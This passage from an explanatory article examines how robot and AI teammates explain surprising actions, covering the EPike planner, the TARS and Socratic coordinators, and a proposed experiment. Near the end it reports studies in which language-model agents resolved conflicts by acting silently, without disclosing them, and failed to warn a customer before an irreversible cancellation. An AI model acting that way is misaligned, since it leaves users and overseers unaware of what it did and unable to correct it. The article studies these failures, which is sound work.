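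The study supports telling people about a failure before it happens and giving the cause. It offers weaker support for EPike's rule, which concerns actions that are surprising but will succeed. Participants only watched and had no task of their own for the robot to interrupt. A fairer test of timing would use the same sentence whether the robot spoke before or after the action.

### What to say once the surprise has happened

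The reactive robot explained itself only after failing, but participants still trusted it more than the baseline robot, which gave no reason. They also found its explanation much more helpful. These results are encouraging for robots that miss the chance to explain first.

Robots can also acknowledge what happened or apologise. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a paper on how AI systems should respond to their own errors, draws on earlier research to distinguish short-term from long-term repair. Explanations and compensation may be enough to restore satisfaction with a service, but apologies seem to matter more for trust, closeness and willingness to come back.

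That research concerns errors, and the robot in the mug case has made none. Apologising for its choice could make the person think there was something wrong with the mug after all, although the robot could reasonably apologise for not warning her. An apology, or an acknowledgement such as "I see that surprised you", would leave her just as puzzled unless the robot also gave the reason for its choice.

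The robot also has to decide how to convey an explanation. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, Ngo (2024) compared four methods in person, using a robot that moved blocks and sometimes failed. The robot explained itself with head movements, either alone or combined with arm movements, a projected image or speech. People preferred speech to the other methods in terms of similarity to humans. Projection was about as effective as the other silent methods, so it might be an option in a kitchen too noisy for speech. The results also suggested that online and in-person studies can agree, which gives some support to experiments that rely on video.

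As with the pan fire, EPike would not start a repair by itself, because in its model the person has already understood. A designer could have the robot watch for signs that she has misunderstood, such as a pause or a hand moving towards the fridge.

If she is already reaching for the juice, the robot should first tell her what she needs to know for her next move: "Make coffee, the mug is fine." While the coffee brews, it can tell her about the mended handle and apologise for not mentioning it sooner.

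## Testing the planner and recognising how it fails

Zhang and Williams tested EPike in simulation, with two copies of the program working together on each task. For comparison, they ran the same tasks with two copies of Pike. They built this version of Pike themselves by simplifying EPike so that it assumes its partner shares its beliefs. Their version left out some features of the original Pike, such as scheduling.

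### EPike against Pike

The tasks came from four domains: variations on the drink task, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences of steps. Zhang and Williams ran each hand-made task 20 times with each planner and set no time limit. The random tasks varied in size and in the number of constraints the two agents disagreed about, from none to three. Each combination had ten tasks, and each planner attempted every task twice under several time limits. Each search ran for at most 1,000 simulated rounds and looked three physical steps ahead.

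On the random tasks, EPike always had a lower failure rate than Pike. Its success rate rose as the time limit increased, especially on larger tasks, and was higher than Pike's once the limit was long enough. A run could also end with neither success nor failure if both agents stopped acting. Zhang and Williams report that when EPike did not succeed, it had usually run out of time before finding a good step, whereas Pike tended to take a wrong one. The pattern was the same on the hand-made tasks.

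Stalling is the less serious mistake in the kitchen, but it is a failure in the pan fire. If the robot in the kitchen does nothing for a while, the person can ask what is wrong, but once she has poured the juice it is too late.

Each combination of size and disagreement had only 20 runs, so the evidence for any one of them is limited. If EPike succeeded in 18 of the 20, for example, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The uncertainty would be even larger than that range suggests, because the runs covered only ten different tasks.

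Zhang and Williams also measured how long each decision took when the search ran for exactly 500 rounds. The time increased with the size of the task and depended heavily on how much the agents disagreed. When they agreed on everything, EPike took only somewhat longer than Pike. Disagreement likely slows EPike partly because it has to check which steps are feasible in each possible world, and three disputed constraints can produce eight worlds. EPike is therefore slowest when its teammate is wrong about the most constraints, which may be when she most needs a quick explanation.

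### What the simulations could not show

No people took part in these runs. Each agent's partner was a copy of the same program, so it revised its beliefs by the same rule that EPike uses to predict a partner's revisions. A person might instead pause to puzzle over an action, or decide that the robot was only clearing the counter. Zhang and Williams also assumed that one agent would get to act first after every step if it chose to, but in a real kitchen the person may already be reaching for the juice when the robot starts to explain.

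The runs also provide almost no evidence about the effect of scoring surprising actions zero. Unlike Pike, EPike models its partner's beliefs, explains, and avoids surprise, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Zhang and Williams did not run a version of EPike without the penalty. Such a version would probably have succeeded about as often, because surprise doesn't slow a software partner down. In the mug case, the penalty would only have added a message.

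### When nobody moves

Zhang and Williams give three reasons why a run can stall. EPike may wrongly predict that its partner will act, the search may run out of time, or EPike may predict that the task will fail whatever it does, for instance because its partner would not trust an explanation. All three look the same from outside, so a designer has to check the planner's scores to tell them apart.

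| Cause | What the scores show | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent expects the other to act | Waiting has a high score, but the predicted action never comes | Search again with waiting ruled out |
| The search ran out of time | Scores change when the same search runs for longer | Allow more time or remove unlikely worlds |
| The partner would not believe the explanation | Every option still scores 0 after a long search | Have the robot show evidence or ask what she thinks is wrong |

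The original drink task, in which the person thinks any pairing will work, can produce the first kind of stall if either partner may go first. Waiting scores 1 because EPike predicts that the person will take a drink at once, and the robot can then fetch the matching container. Explaining the matching rule scores only 0.9, so the robot waits. If the person is waiting to see which container the robot brings, neither moves, and EPike does not search again until it observes an action.

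A timer would solve this problem. If the person has done nothing for ten seconds, the kitchen robot could conclude that its prediction was wrong and plan again without the option of waiting. Explaining would then have the highest score, and a single sentence from the robot would get the task moving. Reasoner and Bezzo designed their search robots to learn in a similar way when something expected doesn't happen, such as when they don't see a teammate where they expected one.

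### When the robot is wrong about its teammate

EPike cannot detect from its own records that it has surprised someone, because it checks for surprise against its model of that person. If the model is wrong, the action looks ordinary both before and after. The signs have to come from the person, who may hesitate, ask what the robot is doing, or take a step the model did not predict. If the model understates what the person knows, the sign is more likely to be a reply of "yes, I know" to an unnecessary explanation.

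The second kind of error is easy to overlook because the task still succeeds. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared when people and language models stepped in to help a student working through brain teasers. In the standard condition, the models' intervention rate was 0.94 and people's was 0.74. On a relative time scale, the models stepped in at 0.24 on average and people at 0.74. Judging a planner only on task success would not penalise such early and frequent help.

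Errors about a person's preferences can also do damage. Earlier work had found that robots can improve coordination and trust by modelling their partner's attitude to risk, but a study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a wrong estimate of that attitude could harm both. A more detailed model of a teammate gives the robot more ways to be wrong about her. EPike's model does not include risk.

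A designer can measure how accurate the robot's model of the person is during normal use. Before each of the person's steps, EPike already works out which actions look best to her, so the robot can record how often she takes one of them. If that rate falls, the robot's judgements about what will surprise her are probably unreliable too.

### When the teammate surprises the robot

The teammate can still surprise the robot despite the penalty. Suppose the robot in the mug case wrongly thinks the person has noticed that someone mended the mug. The robot says nothing, and she takes the juice. She would have known that juice was impossible in the world the robot believed in, so EPike drops that world and promotes one in which she thinks the mug is unusable. The revision is correct, but by then the glass is out of reach and the task has failed, so the robot can only explain the failure.

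The person may also be right. Perhaps she took the juice because she has seen a crack in the mug that the robot's camera missed. EPike can conclude this only if the designer has included a world in which the robot is wrong about the mug. Even then, her action fits both possibilities, that she is wrong or that the robot is, and EPike chooses between them using the robot's ranking. Asking her would be safer than telling her that the mug is fine, and would take EPike no more effort than explaining.

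### Actions the teammate did not see

EPike assumes that everyone sees every action, so if the person leaves the room, the robot's model of her goes out of date without any warning. If the robot explains the mended mug while she is out of the kitchen, EPike will still record that she now knows about it.

*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) addresses this problem using the example of a person and a robot cooking pasta. While the person fetches the pasta from the next room, the robot can turn on the stove, salt the water and clean the counter. When she comes back, she can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so she may add salt again.

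Their planner separates facts a person can observe at any time from facts she can learn only by watching the action, and it tracks when the two partners are in the same place. It then predicts what she will believe on her return and whether any mistake would affect the shared task. In this example, the robot doesn't mention the clean counter because it would not affect the pasta, whereas the mistake about the salt would.

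The robot can prevent the mistake about the salt either by telling her that the water is already salted or by waiting to add the salt until she is there to see it. Waiting saves a message, but it is useful only if the robot has something else to do in the meantime or the salt is not urgent.

Waiting until the person can watch would not help in the mug case, because she would see the robot take the mug and still not understand why. She needs an explanation to know what the robot believes. A planner for a real kitchen has to handle both people who don't know what the robot has done and people who don't know what it believes.

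A person who has been away may also know that she has missed something. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, extended the method to cover what she thinks the robot might have done while she was away. In their example, cubes from two tables have to go into separate boxes. While the person is at the other table fetching a white cube, the robot puts a red cube into one of two opaque boxes and picks up a yellow cube.

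When she returns, she can see that the red cube has gone but not which box it is in, so she doesn't know where to put hers. The robot can tell her, wait for her to ask, or put the yellow cube into the red cube's box while she watches. The last option shows her the right box without speech, because she is undecided and knows that cubes from one table go together. If she firmly believed that the red cube was in the other box, the same movement would contradict her belief and might look like a mistake.

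### TARS, a coordinator that watches the risk

TARS, Zhang's outside coordinator, also handles actions that some team members do not see. According to MIT AeroAstro, in a search and rescue mission it could tell the searchers that someone has already entered a particular room, or that nobody is covering an area where there may be victims. It can also give instructions and ask questions.

Zhang treats the decision to intervene as a planning problem with a limit on the chance of failure. TARS keeps a set of probabilities for what each team member might believe, estimates from these how likely the team is to fail, and steps in only when

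P(failure) > Δ

where Δ is a threshold set in advance. Suppose TARS is watching the kitchen and thinks there is a 15% chance that the person hasn't noticed the mended mug and will take the juice. It will speak if Δ is 10% and keep quiet if Δ is 20%. EPike offers no such adjustment, since its ranking makes it either ignore the 15% or assume the worst.

The threshold applies to failure, so a surprise the team would recover from is no reason to intervene. TARS would therefore probably interrupt less often than a planner that gives every surprise a score of zero. But TARS's estimates depend on a list of possible beliefs that someone has to supply, and the MIT group still wants to reduce the computation it needs.

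Zhang demonstrated both programs in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one test, EPike controlled a robot that had to match the container to the human's drink, and a mistaken belief about the human could make it choose the wrong container. TARS consistently told the robot which drink the human intended. This test shows that a second program can catch EPike's errors if it has better information about the person than EPike does.

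### Socratic, a coach tested with people

The best evidence from people about such coordinators comes from a different system. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, point out that nobody had tested TARS with human team members. They built an AI coach that watches a team, infers what each member intends to do next, and interrupts when those intentions don't fit together. It does so when

g(*x*\*) − g(*x*) > *c* + δ

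Here g(*x*) is the team's expected score with its present intentions, and g(*x*\*) is its expected score if everyone followed the best shared plan. The penalty for an interruption is *c*, and δ is an extra margin to avoid interrupting for small gains.

Seo and colleagues used two computer games in which a person and a robot could not talk and often could not see each other. In Movers, the pair had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and each box needed both of them. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck had 30 time steps to rescue seven victims. They could reach four of the victims only by repairing a bridge together. The coach could see everything. In Movers, *c* was 1 and δ was 5, so the coach spoke only if it expected to save more than six time steps. In Flood, *c* was 0 and δ was 0.1, because lives were at stake in the story.

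Forty people first played the games so that the coach could learn how people behave. In a second experiment, 60 others played either with or without the coach.

| Result | With coach | Without coach |
|---|---|---|
| Movers score | 90.8 | 78.6 |
| Flood score (victims rescued) | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Interruptions in Movers | 3.9 | None |
| Interruptions in Flood | 2.3 | None |

Both score differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01), and the scores already include a deduction for interruptions. In Movers, the coached teams took about 59 time steps, counting each interruption as one step, against 71 for the others. On a 5-point scale, people rated the coach 3.81 in Movers and 3.28 in Flood. Positive ratings outnumbered negative ones on every point except the coach's timing in Flood. One participant complained that a suggestion had come too late and wasted a few moves.

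The trial shows that a few well-chosen messages can help a team whose members cannot otherwise communicate. It does not show that choosing the moments carefully helped, because no group had a coach that spoke constantly or at random. The game also paused until the player clicked to confirm the message, so nobody could make a wrong move while reading.

The messages recommended an action but did not say what the player had misunderstood. Zhang and Williams would consider these messages closer to intent announcements than explanations. In Movers, the player only needed to learn which box to go to. A player who had good reason to think that box was empty might have ignored the advice.

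### Teammates built on language models

Software developers now deal with unexpected actions every day because they hand work to AI agents that edit code on their own. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Among those who mentioned agents making changes beyond the request, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan. EPike's rule produces much the same behaviour.

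Language-model agents don't reliably behave this way. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents information in memory that conflicted with their written procedures. In 887 runs, the agent settled the conflict by acting, and in 98.8% of these it produced no text. Across all 1,383 runs, agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in the remaining 89.0%.

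The paper attributes the silence to the format of the agents' output. When an agent calls a software tool, the call is often its entire response, which leaves no place for an explanation. A designer can fix this by requiring a message before certain kinds of action. Instructing the agent how to resolve conflicts made it less likely to flag exceptions openly. One model, GPT-OSS, flagged an exception openly in 31 of the 79 baseline runs where it wrote anything, but in only 11 of 53 when it had such an instruction.

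More reasoning also doesn't ensure that an agent tells people what they need to know. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five models as customer service agents, with and without a private thinking step before each response. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the thinking step, the agent warned her that it could cancel only the whole order, and she decided to keep the order. With the thinking step, the agent made notes about her request but didn't warn her, and she confirmed the cancellation.

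Li and colleagues then inserted the missing information into failed conversations, just before the agent first changed anything. This corrected the agent's next action more often than adding extra words or the agent's private thoughts did. The missing information was most often a correction of the customer's false assumptions or a statement of what the rules allowed. EPike's explanations similarly state which constraints apply. Because the customers were simulated, the experiment shows that the information changes what happens next, but it doesn't show how a real person would react.

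Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model partner with people in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. In their game, two players sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into bins. Each knows only some of the rules for where the objects belong, and each message counts as a move. Thirty people played 12 games each with four versions of the partner. One version could share information, one could ask for it, one could do both and one could do neither.

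The silent partner needed about as many steps as the one that could both tell and ask, but people found its behaviour more confusing. Success rate, the main measure in the EPike experiments, would not have shown this difference. When the models played each other, those that could only ask generally succeeded more often than those that could only volunteer information. The volunteered information was often redundant or irrelevant. EPike's model of its teammate is meant to prevent such messages, but it can do so only if it is accurate.

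These experiments mostly used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. None of the experiments compared an agent that explains a surprising action before taking it with one that explains it afterward.

### A test of the penalty

To find out whether surprise deserves a score of zero, an experimenter could run three versions of EPike that differ only in the penalty factor for surprising actions: 0, 0.5 and 1. A factor of 1 means no penalty. The choice of tasks matters, because by EPike's scoring rules the three versions often behave identically:

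| Task | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful step is surprising | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| One explanation would prevent the surprise | Explains | Explains | Acts |
| Two explanations are needed, and the partner may make a mistake between them | Explains | Acts | Acts |

An experiment that used only the mug case would therefore show no difference between a full and a partial penalty. To reveal one, the experiment would also need some tasks of the third kind.

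The first round could use simulated partners, but they should not be copies of EPike. Some should misread a surprising action, for example by concluding that the robot has made a mistake, and all should take a few seconds to change their minds. The experimenter could vary the delay and the share of partners who misread the action to find the values at which the penalty starts to help.

*Where Do You Mean?* (2026) describes a useful design for such comparisons. Its robots pass objects to one another, and the experimenters save the state of the simulation after a deliberate drop. They then run the simulation from that state twice, once with a message that changes the receiving robot's beliefs and once without. In the kitchen, all three versions of EPike could start from the same saved state, just before the robot reaches for the mug, so any difference in the result would come from the penalty.

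A second round would need people, with each person assigned at random to one version. The experimenter should measure:

- how often the team succeeds and how long it takes
- how many messages the robot sends, and how many tell the person something she already knows
- how surprised she says she was, and how long she pauses before her next step
- how often she draws the wrong conclusion from what the robot did

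The last measure is the most important and the hardest to obtain. A person may make coffee without having understood anything, so her next step is not enough evidence of understanding. Asking her during the task why the robot took the mug would reveal what she believes, but it would also prompt her to think about it. The experimenter could ask half of the participants immediately and the others only at the end. Each person should also face few surprises, since someone who has already seen the robot do two odd things will be more prepared for a third.

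The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 20% of people misread a silent action and 10% still misread it after an explanation, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 200 people for each version. The Socratic trial had 30 in each group. Showing that silence is safe would be harder still. In the mug case, silence saves time only if people read the action correctly more than 99% of the time, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 trials with no misreadings.
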